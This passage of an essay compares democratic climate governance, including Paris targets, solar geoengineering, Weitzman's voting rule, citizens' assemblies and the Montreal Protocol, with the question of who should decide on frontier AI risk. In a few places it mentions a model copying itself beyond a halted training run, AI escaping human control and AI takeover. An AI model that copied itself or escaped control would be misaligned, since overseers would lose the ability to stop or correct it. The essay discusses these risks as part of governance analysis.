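| Cost of restraint | Trillions of dollars across the whole economy | Less direct spending, but possibly large lost benefits |

The small number of AI developers makes public control easier. A climate law has to change how people heat their homes, travel and farm, whereas a law on frontier AI needs to reach only a few companies and their data centres. Those companies could also agree among themselves more easily than billions of emitters could, but they would be deciding for everyone else. Their small number therefore favours democratic decisions, at least for now. *Notes from the other existential risk* quotes researchers at the organisation GovAI, who warn that controlling which systems companies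 build becomes less feasible as more companies learn how to build them.

The need for speed is a reason to let a few people decide, but mainly when the decision is to stop. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman 2015) cites calculations that if the world ended all carbon dioxide emissions overnight, about 70% of the peak excess in the atmosphere would remain a century later, and about 40% after a thousand years. Nobody can halt global warming at once, but an engineer who halts a training run can immediately end the danger from it, provided the model hasn't copied itself elsewhere. Emergency powers would therefore be much more useful for AI than for climate change. The case for letting a few people decide to go ahead is weaker, and Newman himself says that if safety work can't keep up with AI, regulation will have to slow AI down.

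Measurement is harder for AI. In Paris, governments could state their goal in degrees of warming, and anyone with the right instruments can check whether the world is meeting it. Frontier AI has no such unit, since a model's ability to complete a 12-hour task does not correspond to any particular probability of catastrophe. The companies know their models best, but without such a unit, outsiders can't check a company's claim that a risk is small. This is a good reason to give independent inspectors access to the models rather than defer to the companies, though it doesn't settle who should act on what the inspectors find.

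The writers disagree about whether climate change or AI has a threshold beyond which harm suddenly becomes much worse. Dahlgren sees a strong likeness between climate tipping points and the moment when AI might begin to improve itself rapidly. *Notes from the other existential risk* argues that campaigners gave the false impression of such a threshold by emphasising 1.5°C so heavily. When 2024 became the first full year above that level, they had to explain that all was not lost. Newman agrees that climate targets are "rallying cries" and thinks most harms from AI also grow gradually. The exception, in Newman's view, is that AI could escape human control at some level of ability, and nobody knows what that level is.

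If harm grows gradually, voters can try a policy, watch the results and change it, but if there might be a sudden threshold, they have to set a limit before seeing the damage. As Newman says, any such limit will be somewhat arbitrary. Speed limits are arbitrary too, so this isn't a good reason to have no limit, though some people treat it as one. When scientists can't determine the number, the choice depends on how much safety people want and what they would give up for it, which favours including the wider public in the decision.

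Climate damage can last for centuries, but Newman sees no plausible way for it to kill everyone, as AI might. This difference strengthens the case for requiring broad agreement before going ahead with AI development, but not before halting it.

Experts agree much less about AI than about climate change. If they all put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, the public could accept that figure and argue only about whether to run the risk. When some say 20% and others nearly zero, choosing whom to believe becomes part of the decision. A company deciding alone can pick the experts who suit it. That is a reason to let a wider body decide, though voters may also pick the experts they like.

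Chatonsky wants a panel for AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. It would be independent of the laboratories, report perhaps every six months and protect researchers who are first to spot a danger. The UN agreed in 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI, but Chatonsky's proposal goes further by including shared tests and common definitions of dangerous abilities. Like the IPCC, such a panel would leave others to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Notes from the other existential risk* also describes how campaigners spent years repeating that 97% of scientists agreed, in the mistaken hope that facts alone would bring action.

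The same author says that restraint is harder to argue for in AI because nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. That understates the benefits of fossil fuels, which heated homes and powered industry for generations. The more important difference is that clean energy is now often cheaper than coal and oil, so even people who don't care about the climate have a reason to switch. Newman doubts that safe AI will ever have a similar advantage over unsafe AI. If he is right, the market won't eventually make laws unnecessary. Large benefits are a reason to accept more risk, but not to let companies choose how much, because the public includes the patients waiting for cures.

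Newman expected the cost of AI safety to be trivial compared with the trillions of dollars needed to replace the world's energy system. That was probably too optimistic, given how much computing power monitoring alone uses. A long pause would also leave expensive data centres idle. By Bregman's figures, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are spending three times the cost of the Marshall Plan, which rebuilt Europe after the Second World War, on AI infrastructure in 2026. Companies and investors would bear most of the direct cost of AI rules, whereas nearly every household notices a fuel tax. Voters may therefore find AI rules easier to support than climate rules. They may also overlook losses that never appear on a bill, such as a medicine arriving five years late. This difference in costs favours a public decision in which companies can present evidence about them.

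### The country that wants the most

Climate change is a poor match for AI in one important way, since no single company's emissions determine the Earth's temperature. Solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) is a closer match. Häggström calls it perhaps the closest analogy to releasing superhuman AI, because it could greatly affect almost everyone.

The best-known method would use high-flying aircraft to spread reflective particles in the stratosphere, where they would block about 1% of incoming sunlight. Volcanic eruptions can have a similar effect. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the Earth's surface cooled by about 0.5°C for a year or two. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, reports that a deliberate programme could start to lower global temperatures within months. However, the cooling would be uneven, and climate models give conflicting predictions about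 whether rainfall would rise or fall in some regions. A country that used this method to relieve its own heatwaves might disrupt the monsoon in another country.

Cutting emissions has what economists call a free-rider problem. Cuts are expensive and benefit everybody, so each country hopes that others will make them, and the world cuts too little. Weitzman argues that solar geoengineering has the opposite problem, a free-driver problem. It is so cheap that the country wanting the most of it can set the level for everyone, and the world gets too much. He cites an estimate that offsetting this century's projected warming would cost about $8 billion a year.

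Suppose three countries have equal populations. Country A wants no cooling, B wants 1 unit and C wants 3. If B provides 1 unit, C will add 2 more. A and B can't easily remove the particles, so everyone ends up with C's 3 units.

We can compare the possible levels by adding up how far each of the three countries is from the level it wants. With no cooling, B is 1 unit short and C is 3 short, for a total of 4. Weitzman thinks too much geoengineering is probably more dangerous than too little, and suggests, "somewhat arbitrarily", giving excess three times the weight of shortfall.

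| Units of cooling | Total loss if excess and shortfall count equally | Total loss if excess counts triple |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |

C's preferred level is the worst of the three in both columns. If excess and shortfall are equally bad, the best level is 1, and a simple majority would choose it. B and C would vote to go from 0 to 1, and then A and B would refuse to go further. If excess is three times as bad as shortfall, the best level is 0.

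Weitzman's voting rule takes this into account. Raising the level of geoengineering would need three-quarters of the votes, while one-quarter would be enough to lower it. B and C have only two-thirds of the votes, so they can't start. If cooling had already begun, A could end it with its third. The rule therefore leads to 0 units, the best level in the right-hand column. Weitzman proves that this works for any number of countries in his model. If excess is *h* times as bad as shortfall, the level with the smallest total loss is the one that survives when every increase needs a share of the votes equal to

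*h* / (*h* + 1)

The proof needs strong assumptions. Countries may want different amounts of cooling, but they must all agree on how much worse excess is than shortfall. The loss must grow steadily with each unit of excess or shortfall, without sudden jumps. Governments also have to obey the vote, and Weitzman admits that very few international votes have been binding. He asks whether his proposal is naive and answers "Almost surely yes." But he thinks vague calls for oversight are not enough, because somebody eventually has to say how a final decision would work.

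Frontier AI has a version of the free-driver problem. The developer willing to accept the most risk can expose everyone to it. Training a leading model is expensive, but investors pay for it in the hope of large profits, so the cost doesn't restrain the most eager company. Unlike the unilateralist's curse, this would happen even if every developer judged the odds correctly, because developers want different things.

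Weitzman's rule is harder to transfer to AI. If too much AI is 99 times as bad as too little, the formula requires a 99% majority for every step forward. Eighty million people could then block the rest of the world's eight billion, which is close to the society of stalemates that Hansson warned about. People would also disagree about how much worse one error is than the other. The rule is better suited to choices made in small steps, such as how quickly companies may increase the computing power they use for training, than to a single gamble on extinction.

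The timing in Weitzman's proposal does apply to AI. Ideally, he would have countries agree on the required majority well before anyone is ready to act, while they don't yet know whether they will want a lot of geoengineering or none. For AI that moment has partly passed, because the United States and its leading companies already know they are ahead. They may be less willing to accept a strict rule than they would have been ten years ago.

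Some researchers doubt that geoengineering is cheap enough to cause a free-driver problem. Weitzman thought that any determined country with a medium-sized economy could do it. But according to Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024), Wake Smith said only the largest economies could afford the aircraft needed to cool the poles. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) also reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. Reynolds and Wagner, however, explored in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering* whether private groups could cool the planet with many small balloons. If the doubters are right, geoengineering is more like frontier AI in that only a few rich actors could do either.

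### Who asked permission?

Scientists have tried to agree on how to involve the public before anyone deliberately changes the climate. The second of the Oxford Principles, a leading set of guidelines, is public participation. Under this principle, researchers should, wherever possible, "notify, consult, and ideally obtain the prior informed consent of" the people their work affects (quoted in Wong, 2016, *Consenting to Geoengineering*).

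Harvard's SCoPEx experiment faced such demands. It began in 2015, funded mostly by foundations and philanthropists. Its scientists wanted to release a small amount of chalk-like particles from a high-altitude balloon to study how they spread and reflected light. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, they gave up a test flight over Sweden after Indigenous groups and environmentalists organised against it. They abandoned the project in 2024. In May that year, the city council of Alameda, California, stopped another team's cloud-brightening experiment, which the council had learned about from the *New York Times*.

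Many of the objectors feared that research would lead to deployment, and the small quantity of chalk wasn't the main concern. That fear is reasonable, but because of it, people in one place stopped an experiment that might have taught everyone something about the dangers. A local veto is a poor substitute for a decision by all the people geoengineering would affect.

In 2022 Make Sunsets, a small American company, launched balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without the government's approval. Mexico's environment ministry announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments, but the company carried on in the United States, selling "cooling credits" to customers who want to pay for reflected sunlight. By 2024 it had raised more than $1.2 million from venture capital firms. Michigan Public (2024) reported that it would need far more material, and probably special planes, to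 cool the planet measurably. Kloosterman (2026) reported in *What happened to Make Sunsets?* that the company had 13 months of cash left in December 2026. Mexico's response shows that one government can act within months against a project on its own soil, but it couldn't stop the company from launching balloons across the border.

Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company founded in 2023, has much more money. It had raised $15 million by 2024 and $75 million by September 2026. Young (2026) reports in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* that its backers include the investment company of Italy's Agnelli family, and that it has hired Washington lobbyists to seek regulations and possible government contracts.

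In April 2026 the solar geoengineering startup Stardust published 14 pages of safety guidelines for a field with few rules (Hiar, 2026, *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*). OpenAI and Anthropic did much the same when they wrote their own safety frameworks. Stardust also kept its particle secret for years, revealing only in May that it consists of amorphous silica half a micron wide (E&E News, *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*). Politico reported that the company had told potential investors as early as 2023 that it had already tested particles outdoors at low altitude (cited in SRM360, *Outdoor Experiments*).

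Stardust says it is pursuing research, not deployment. In *From Particles to Policy* (2026), its researchers call deployment premature and predict that states would most plausibly authorise, pay for and oversee any large programme jointly. Irvine's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, has promised to let independent scientists check the work. Stardust has shown more caution than Make Sunsets, but the climate economist Gernot Wagner warns in Temple's *How one controversial startup hopes to cool the planet* that venture capital could "drive the timelines"; the investors may be less patient than the company.

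The Harvard team accepted that it needed consent and stopped when it couldn't get it, while Make Sunsets went ahead without asking. These are only a few cases, but they show that a voluntary rule restrains only those who take it seriously, so others can continue the work. An AI company that pauses alone likewise leaves the work to companies that haven't paused.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body, is spending £56.8 million to find out whether cooling the climate could ever be feasible, safe and governable. Like the public AI programme that Lazar and Pascal want, this research gives governments a source of knowledge besides the companies that hope to sell to them. But public decisions have lagged behind the research. Lazard reports that countries have proposed two resolutions on the subject at the UN Environment Assembly and adopted neither. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's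 Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that more than 250 researchers, advocates and funders met behind closed doors in Iceland in October 2026 and were still divided over money, governance and deployment.

### What would count as consent?

People mean different things when they ask for consent. Wong distinguishes explicit, implied and hypothetical consent, and finds problems with all three.

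Explicit consent, the kind doctors seek from patients, is the clearest way to make a decision legitimate. But asking everyone alive would be difficult, and future generations can't consent. It is also unclear what being informed would mean when even scientists don't know what will happen. Frontier AI raises the same difficulties.

The argument from implied consent holds that a society that accepts the risk of one technology has in effect agreed to others that are no more dangerous. Starr based his limits for nuclear power on this kind of comparison. Wong objects that the method needs an objective measure of risk, which geoengineering doesn't have because nobody knows the probabilities. Wong also objects that it lets the experts who make the comparison consent for everyone else. An AI company that defends a release by comparing its risk with that of driving is open to both objections.

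Hypothetical consent depends on what people would agree to under suitable conditions, such as being fully rational or having to bargain fairly. A person who hasn't agreed may reasonably ask why an imaginary agreement should count, though the idea is appealing because it doesn't require a vote. Wong adds that geoengineering could reshape how people live, and that people with different religions and ideas of a good society might never agree on it, even under ideal conditions.

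Hypothetical consent can still help justify some decisions about AI. An engineer who shuts down a runaway model relies on it, because people with almost any view of a good life would want the model stopped. It is much less useful for deciding whether to accept a 1% chance of extinction in return for medical progress, since reasonable people would disagree.

Wong argues that the choice between the three depends on what kind of democracy a person believes in. Someone who wants citizens to take part directly will ask for explicit consent, while someone who trusts elected representatives may be content if people would accept the institutions that decide. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to call geoengineering undemocratic merely because people can't vote on it directly. By the same reasoning, a decision about AI isn't undemocratic merely because there was no world referendum on it. But this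 does little to justify leaving the decision to companies, because voters can't choose or remove the people who run them as they can their elected representatives.

Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that the need for consent to solar geoengineering can be overridden, given the worsening climate crisis and the slow response to it. This is the argument from urgency applied to geoengineering. Even if it justifies acting without some people's agreement, it leaves open who may act.

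### A technology with few customers

Geoengineering and AI differ in several ways, including why people disagree about them. Countries might want different amounts of cooling because a warmer or wetter climate would help some and hurt others. Almost nobody wants human extinction, and people disagree about AI mostly because they judge the odds of it differently or value AI's benefits differently. Better evidence could therefore bring them closer together than it could bring countries that want different amounts of cooling.

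Geoengineering also gives people more chances to change their minds than AI does. Particles stay in the stratosphere for only a year or two, so planes have to keep replacing them. The danger is in stopping suddenly after many years. The Salata Institute's *The science and ethics of solar geoengineering* explains that temperatures would then climb quickly as the accumulated greenhouse gases took full effect, which scientists call termination shock. A company can switch off an AI model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall the copies once it publishes the model for anyone to download.

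The largest difference is commercial. Stardust plans to sell to governments, and Make Sunsets' finances suggest that hardly anyone else would pay for cooling. AI companies sell to businesses and ordinary people. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion in January 2025 to $45 billion in May 2026, by Bregman's figures. Those customers have good reasons to oppose a halt, and their money lets the companies build the next model without asking a parliament for funds. Governments may be able to prevent large-scale geoengineering just by refusing to buy it, although they would still need to restrain one another, whereas preventing a dangerous AI model would require them to ban something that millions of people already pay for.

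## How well have democracies handled climate change?

People who want public control over AI risk often cite climate policy as a model. Critics reply that democracies have been failing at it for more than thirty years. Both sides can find support in the figures, but how to interpret them depends on what else might explain them, such as cheap solar panels.

### How governments set climate limits

No single body decides how much the planet may warm. The IPCC assesses published research, and governments approve its main summaries line by line, but it does not recommend policies. Governments agree on common aims in treaties. National legislatures then pass, or fail to pass, the taxes, subsidies and standards that change which fuels people burn.

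Governments were slow to set precise aims. In the 1992 climate convention, they promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate without saying how much warming was dangerous. A limit of 2°C gained support from the mid-1990s, and the Paris Agreement added 1.5°C in 2015 (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019, *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*). Scientists could describe the damage at each level, but governments chose the limits. This is roughly the division of labour that Chauncey Starr wanted for nuclear power.

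Enforcement is much weaker. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave rich countries binding targets, but the United States never ratified it. In the Paris Agreement, countries agreed on a limit to warming, but each country chooses its own pledge and faces no penalty for missing it.

### Emissions and warming since 1990

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' pledges with the treaty's aims in its annual Emissions Gap Report, most recently in October 2026. Global greenhouse gas emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as in 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). They grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that, so they were more than 50% higher in 2025 than in 1990.

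The slowdown hides large differences between countries. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints much of UNEP's summary, shows that 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes over the past decade, while another 124 added 7.2 billion tonnes.

Projected warming has improved more than emissions have. Before the Paris Agreement, scientists expected 3 to 3.5°C of warming by the end of the century, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn puts that figure at around 4°C, which would make the improvement larger. The 2026 figures come from Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

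| Path | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Expected before the Paris Agreement | 3–3.5°C |
| Current policies, 2026 | 2.8°C |
| All pledges kept, 2026 | 2.6°C |
| Paris aim | Well below 2°C, and 1.5°C if possible |

UNEP calculates that five more years of emissions at today's level would raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. The fall in projected warming from 3–3.5°C to 2.8°C is therefore equivalent to avoiding 10 to 35 years of emissions at that level. This is a large improvement, but 2.8°C is still far above the limit that governments set themselves.

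In 2026 UNEP concluded for the first time that the world could no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C of warming by more than 0.1°C. "We've spent decades postponing cuts to emissions and now we're facing the consequences," said Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote the report (quoted in Shah 2026, *Five Facts You Need To Know From The U.N.'s Major Emissions Gap*). On the best path still open, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That path requires a 45% cut in emissions by 2035, but countries' pledges would deliver only 11 to 15%. According to the climate scientist Rogelj (2026), many countries also need stronger policies just to keep their pledges, and those on track have typically set weak targets.

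### Votes, treaties and cheap solar panels

According to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025), UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering warming projections and encouraging renewable energy. UNEP isn't a neutral judge, because it is part of the United Nations, which sponsored the agreement. We also can't observe how the decade would have gone without the treaty.

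Cheap technology would explain much of the improvement even without the treaty. Electricity from new solar plants became about 90% cheaper during the 2010s, and solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, mainly because grid electricity was expensive and unreliable. Some of the fall in projected warming may therefore reflect earlier forecasts that were too pessimistic about solar power, rather than politicians keeping their promises.

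Solar panels needed political support to become cheap. Governments paid for much of the early research, and Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in the 1990s. In 2000 Germany's parliament, with a majority of Social Democrats and Greens, guaranteed anyone who supplied solar power to the grid a fixed price for twenty years. German households paid for this through a surcharge on their electricity bills. The guarantee created a market large enough to justify big factories, most of which Chinese companies eventually built with help from their government. German voters thus paid for a benefit that went largely to people in other countries, which is the opposite of what the theory of free riding predicts.

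Democracies found it easier to pay for clean energy than to tax dirty energy. Voters in Washington State rejected carbon taxes in 2016 and 2018. France's government dropped a planned increase in fuel tax in December 2018, less than three weeks after the "yellow vest" protests began.

Elections can also undo progress. The United States left the Paris Agreement for a second time in January 2026, which UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* estimates cancels about 0.1°C of earlier improvement in projected warming. In 2025 Congress also cut many of the clean-energy subsidies it had passed three years before. These reversals probably did less harm than headlines suggested, as Tandon and Keating (2025) report that emissions cuts elsewhere were likely to outweigh them.

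### Do democracies do better than dictatorships?

Political scientists have compared how democracies and dictatorships handle climate change. In theory, democracies should do more. A small ruling elite that owns polluting industries bears much of the cost of limiting them, while everyone shares the benefit. A typical voter would lose less, and so has less reason to oppose limits. Elected leaders also need the support of millions of people, so they have to provide things that many people want, such as clean air, whereas a dictator can stay in power by rewarding a few supporters.

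Bättig and Bernauer (2009), in *National Institutions and Global Public Goods*, tested whether democracies did more to limit climate change, using data on 185 countries from 1990 to 2004. They scored each country's political commitment to limiting climate change from 0 to 1 and examined its emissions separately. Democracies made stronger commitments, but the effect of democracy on emissions was ambiguous.

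| Country | Commitment | Average yearly change in emissions per person, 1990–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.95 | −0.6% |
| Germany | 0.85 | −1.3% |
| Norway | 0.83 | +1.8% |
| China | 0.65 | +4.4% |
| United States | 0.63 | +0.1% |
| North Korea | 0.52 | −4.6% |
| Iran | 0.45 | +3.9% |

*Selected countries, from Bättig and Bernauer.*

Emissions are also a poor measure of political effort. North Korea's fell fastest of those in the table because its economy had collapsed. Germany's fell partly because inefficient East German factories closed after reunification, and Britain's fell partly because power stations switched from coal to cheaper gas. China's emissions rose from a low level as hundreds of millions of people escaped poverty. Bättig and Bernauer found that democracies struggled most with transport, where cutting emissions is most likely to restrict people's freedom to travel.

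*The limits of democracy in tackling climate change* (Povitkina, 2018) examined whether corruption explains why some democracies do so much better than others. More democracy went with lower carbon dioxide emissions per person only where corruption was low. Where corruption was high, democracies did no better than authoritarian countries. The study covered 144 countries from 1970 to 2011. It scored each from 0 to 10 for how free and fair its elections were and how widely people could vote, speak and organise, and on a similar scale for how little corruption it had. The comparison allowed for differences in countries' economies, geography and populations.

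An emissions law does little if inspectors take bribes to underreport pollution. Companies that expect their rivals to cheat also have less reason to obey the law. *The Impact of Corruption on Climate Change Mitigation* (Sundström, Harring and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 200 studies and found that corruption raises emissions. Corruption also leads to deforestation, which leaves fewer trees to absorb carbon.

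Such comparisons can't prove that democracy or honest government causes lower emissions, because countries with both also differ from others in many other ways. Povitkina counts the carbon a country emits within its borders, so a rich democracy looks better if it buys its steel from China instead of making it. Her data also end before solar power became cheap in most of the world. Still, her results don't support the idea that authoritarian governments have a general advantage.

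People who believe authoritarian governments handle climate change better usually have China in mind. *Fossil-Fueled Roots of Climate Inaction in Authoritarian Regimes* notes that most researchers also focus on China, though authoritarian countries have accounted for more than 40% of per capita emissions since 1990. China's solar factories are a real achievement, but they don't show how well other authoritarian countries, such as Iran, have handled climate change.

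### The case for suspending democracy

Some writers have concluded that democracy itself is the obstacle to dealing with climate change. In 2007, David Shearman and Joseph Wayne Smith called liberal democracy the fundamental cause of environmental destruction. In 2009, the British scientist James Lovelock called for suspending democracy to fight a war on emissions. The Bennett School (2021) describes both views and warns that such hasty measures would endanger justice and equality.

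The philosopher Ross Mittiga makes a more careful argument in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (2021). He distinguishes two sources of a government's right to rule. Foundational legitimacy requires a government to keep its citizens safe, now and in the future. Contingent legitimacy requires it to use power in ways that citizens find acceptable, which today usually means through elections and respect for rights. In normal times a government can do both, but when it can't, Mittiga thinks safety must come first, because people must survive before they can live well. Many democracies accepted this during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they restricted travel and gatherings and sometimes postponed elections.

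Mittiga suggests that a government might be justified in setting aside democratic procedures if they prevent it from averting a climate catastrophe. His examples include limiting how much meat people eat, censoring climate denial, barring candidates with close ties to polluting industries, and overturning referendums against carbon taxes. He also imagines a supreme court of climate experts that could strike down harmful laws. He calls all this a warning, not an endorsement, and argues that governments that want to avoid such choices should act before an emergency forces them.

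Mittiga sets conditions on this special power that matter for AI too. It must be necessary, have a reasonable chance of success, and go no further than the danger requires. A government that is the source of the danger can't claim such power, which is why he rejects the Chilean government's use of martial law against protesters in 2019. An AI company that helped create the urgency would have trouble meeting this last condition.

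He leaves open whether authoritarian governments protect the climate better, so his argument shows only that suspending democracy could be legitimate if it worked. Lovelock's idea would work only if the ruler who seized power used it to cut emissions, but a ruler who no longer has to face voters might choose to sell oil instead.

Brinkmann (2025) raises a more basic objection about how anyone knows that safety is at stake. In *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*, a review of Mittiga's later book of the same name, Brinkmann doubts that the two kinds of legitimacy can be separated. Every society lives with some crime and disorder, and how much is tolerable is for its citizens to decide. So is how much climate risk is too much and what people should give up to reduce it. Brinkmann compares this to a visit to the doctor. A patient who will soon die without drastically changing their habits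 should obviously change them. If the habits threaten only the patient's quality of life, some risks may be worth taking, and the patient has to weigh them.

This objection is even stronger for AI because experts disagree so widely about the size of the risk. A company that bypassed the public for the sake of safety would already have decided how much risk people should accept, which is the main question in dispute.

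Other critics conclude from the same failures that Western states need more democracy, not less. ZNetwork's *Eco-authoritarianism or real upgraded democracy* argues that these states are hardly democratic at all when examined closely, and that this explains their weak climate policies. Two governments have tried a version of what these critics propose.

### The citizens' assemblies in France and Ireland

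A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. After the yellow-vest protests, French President Emmanuel Macron set up a Citizens' Convention on Climate. Organisers telephoned random numbers and picked 150 people who matched the population by age, sex, education, occupation and region. The members met for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020 to find fair ways to cut France's emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030.

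France's Citizens' Convention for Climate produced 149 proposals, many of them stricter than anything the government had planned. Its members wanted compulsory home insulation, a lower speed limit on motorways and an end to many domestic flights. They did not propose a new carbon tax, the policy that had set off the yellow vest protests.

Macron had promised that the proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. He rejected three of them at once, including the speed limit and a tax on dividends. Others became law in weaker forms. For example, the members wanted to ban flights between cities within four hours of each other by train, but the law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours, which ended only three routes.

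The share of proposals that succeeded depends on whether partial measures count. The environmental news site Reporterre found in March 2021, as parliament began debating the main law, that the government had taken up only about 10% of them unchanged. The government also counted partial measures and claimed a much higher share. The members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

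Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had 99 members and a judge as chair. A polling company recruited the members to match the population by age, sex, social class and region. They spent two weekends on climate change in autumn 2017 and made 13 recommendations, each with the support of at least 80% of those voting. Four in five said they would pay higher taxes on activities that emit a lot of carbon.

A parliamentary committee then reviewed the recommendations, and several became law. In 2020 parliament approved yearly increases that would bring the carbon tax to €100 a tonne in 2030. A 2021 law set five-year limits on national emissions and strengthened an independent advisory council, broadly as the assembly had asked. But parliament did not adopt a tax on emissions from farming, the country's largest source, although 89% of the assembly's members had supported one. Emissions have also fallen much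 more slowly than the law requires. The law aims for a 51% cut between 2018 and 2030, but in May 2025 Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency expected a cut of 23% at most.

Both assemblies suggest that ordinary people will accept fairly strict limits, even ones that cost them money, once they have studied a problem. That is evidence against the claim that voters are too short-sighted to deal with long-term dangers. But people who agree to spend weekends discussing climate policy may care more about it than those who decline. An assembly's support for a measure also doesn't prove that the wider public agrees. The other 67 million people in France had not heard the evidence, and polls found that most of them opposed the lower speed limit.

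The Irish assembly had more influence on legislation than the French one, perhaps because a parliamentary committee with members from every party took up its recommendations. The French assembly depended on a promise from President Macron alone. If a government or an AI company convenes an assembly on AI risk and remains free to ignore it, the assembly's advice will probably be weakened or dropped, as many of the French proposals were.

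### The trouble with deadlines

Campaigners who found these processes too slow tried to speed them up by setting deadlines. The best known, "12 years to save the planet", came from an IPCC report of October 2018. The report estimated that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, 12 to 34 years later, if it continued at the same rate. Newspapers presented the earliest date as the last chance to avoid catastrophe.

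Asayama and colleagues trace how climate danger came to be expressed as a deadline. Governments first defined "dangerous" climate change as a temperature. Scientists then worked out how much carbon dioxide people could emit before reaching that temperature, and finally how long it would take to emit that much. Each step made the danger easier to understand, but the deadline made the damage seem sudden, whereas most climate damage grows gradually.

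They see several dangers in this. When a deadline passes without an obvious disaster, people may stop believing the scientists. An "emergency" can become an excuse for authoritarian rule or solar geoengineering, even if those who declared it wanted neither. A countdown also favors policies that meet a numerical target, whether or not they are fair. Politicians who can't meet a deadline will be tempted to extend it, for instance by allowing temperatures to exceed the limit temporarily.

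UNEP's 2026 report contains a good example of an extension. The older path to 1.5°C assumed that deep cuts would begin in 2020, while the new one begins in 2025 and allows a larger overshoot. In 2035, the full pledges would leave emissions 25 billion tonnes above the old path but 16 billion tonnes above the new one, so the gap shrinks without any cut in emissions. UNEP explains the change openly and had little choice, because 2020 has passed. But a reader who compares only the headline figures would think the world had come closer to its goal.

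Some deadlines are well founded, however. In 2017, "Three years to safeguard our climate", an essay in *Nature* by seven prominent climate figures, warned that the Paris temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions did not start falling by 2020. When the three years were up, Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked what should happen next. Emissions fell only briefly, and UNEP no longer expects the world to meet the 1.5°C goal without a significant overshoot. The essay was therefore largely right about 1.5°C, though keeping warming well below 2°C is still possible.

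People are likely to make the same mistakes with forecasts about AI. If no AI has taken over by the end of 2029, many people will say that Paul Christiano raised a false alarm by warning of a high risk within three years, even though a high risk is not a certainty. Legislators would do better to set deadlines for their own decisions, such as when a law on testing must take effect, than to announce a date for the disaster.

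### The treaty that worked

Governments have handled one global environmental danger well. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. American regulators banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it came into force in January 1989.

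The original treaty only required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. As the evidence became stronger and substitutes improved, governments tightened the treaty to require rich countries to stop production by 1996. Every country has since joined, and together they have ended about 99% of their production and use of the controlled chemicals. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the planet to return to its 1980 condition around 2040.

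Limiting CFCs was easier because only a few companies made them. The American firm DuPont alone produced about a quarter of the world's supply. DuPont had fought regulation for years, but in 1986 it began to support international limits. It expected the United States to act anyway and did not want to face restrictions that its foreign rivals escaped. It could also hope to sell the substitutes. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar reasons to ask for rules that would bind all developers, and DuPont's history suggests that such requests can be useful even when they are self-interested.

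The treaty's trade rules made it expensive to stay out. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty or import products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Each time another country joined, those still outside lost suppliers and customers. This reversed the free-rider problem that weakens climate agreements. Poorer countries also got ten extra years to comply and money from a shared fund.

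Cheating was also hard to hide. In 2018 scientists noticed that the amount of one banned gas in the atmosphere was declining more slowly than it should have been. They traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China, and emissions there soon fell. A secret AI training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere, though it needs many chips and a lot of electricity.

Frontier AI is more like CFCs than carbon dioxide in that it has few producers, and they depend on a few suppliers. But refrigerators work just as well with a different gas, while no one knows how to replace a dangerous AI model with a safe one that is equally useful. DuPont would probably have fought restrictions on CFCs for longer if it had had no substitute to sell.

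### What this record can and cannot show about AI

Nobody can compare these results with those of a world where a few people made all the climate decisions. Comparing democracies with dictatorships is a poor substitute, because both share one atmosphere. Even a wise dictator of a single country would be tempted to leave other countries to cut emissions. Much of the failure therefore comes from having nearly two hundred separate governments, and would remain if none of them held elections.

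Leaving AI to the companies would not solve that problem, because rival companies are in much the same position as the countries in the climate talks. Only a single ruler over the whole industry would avoid the problem, and people would then have to trust that ruler completely.

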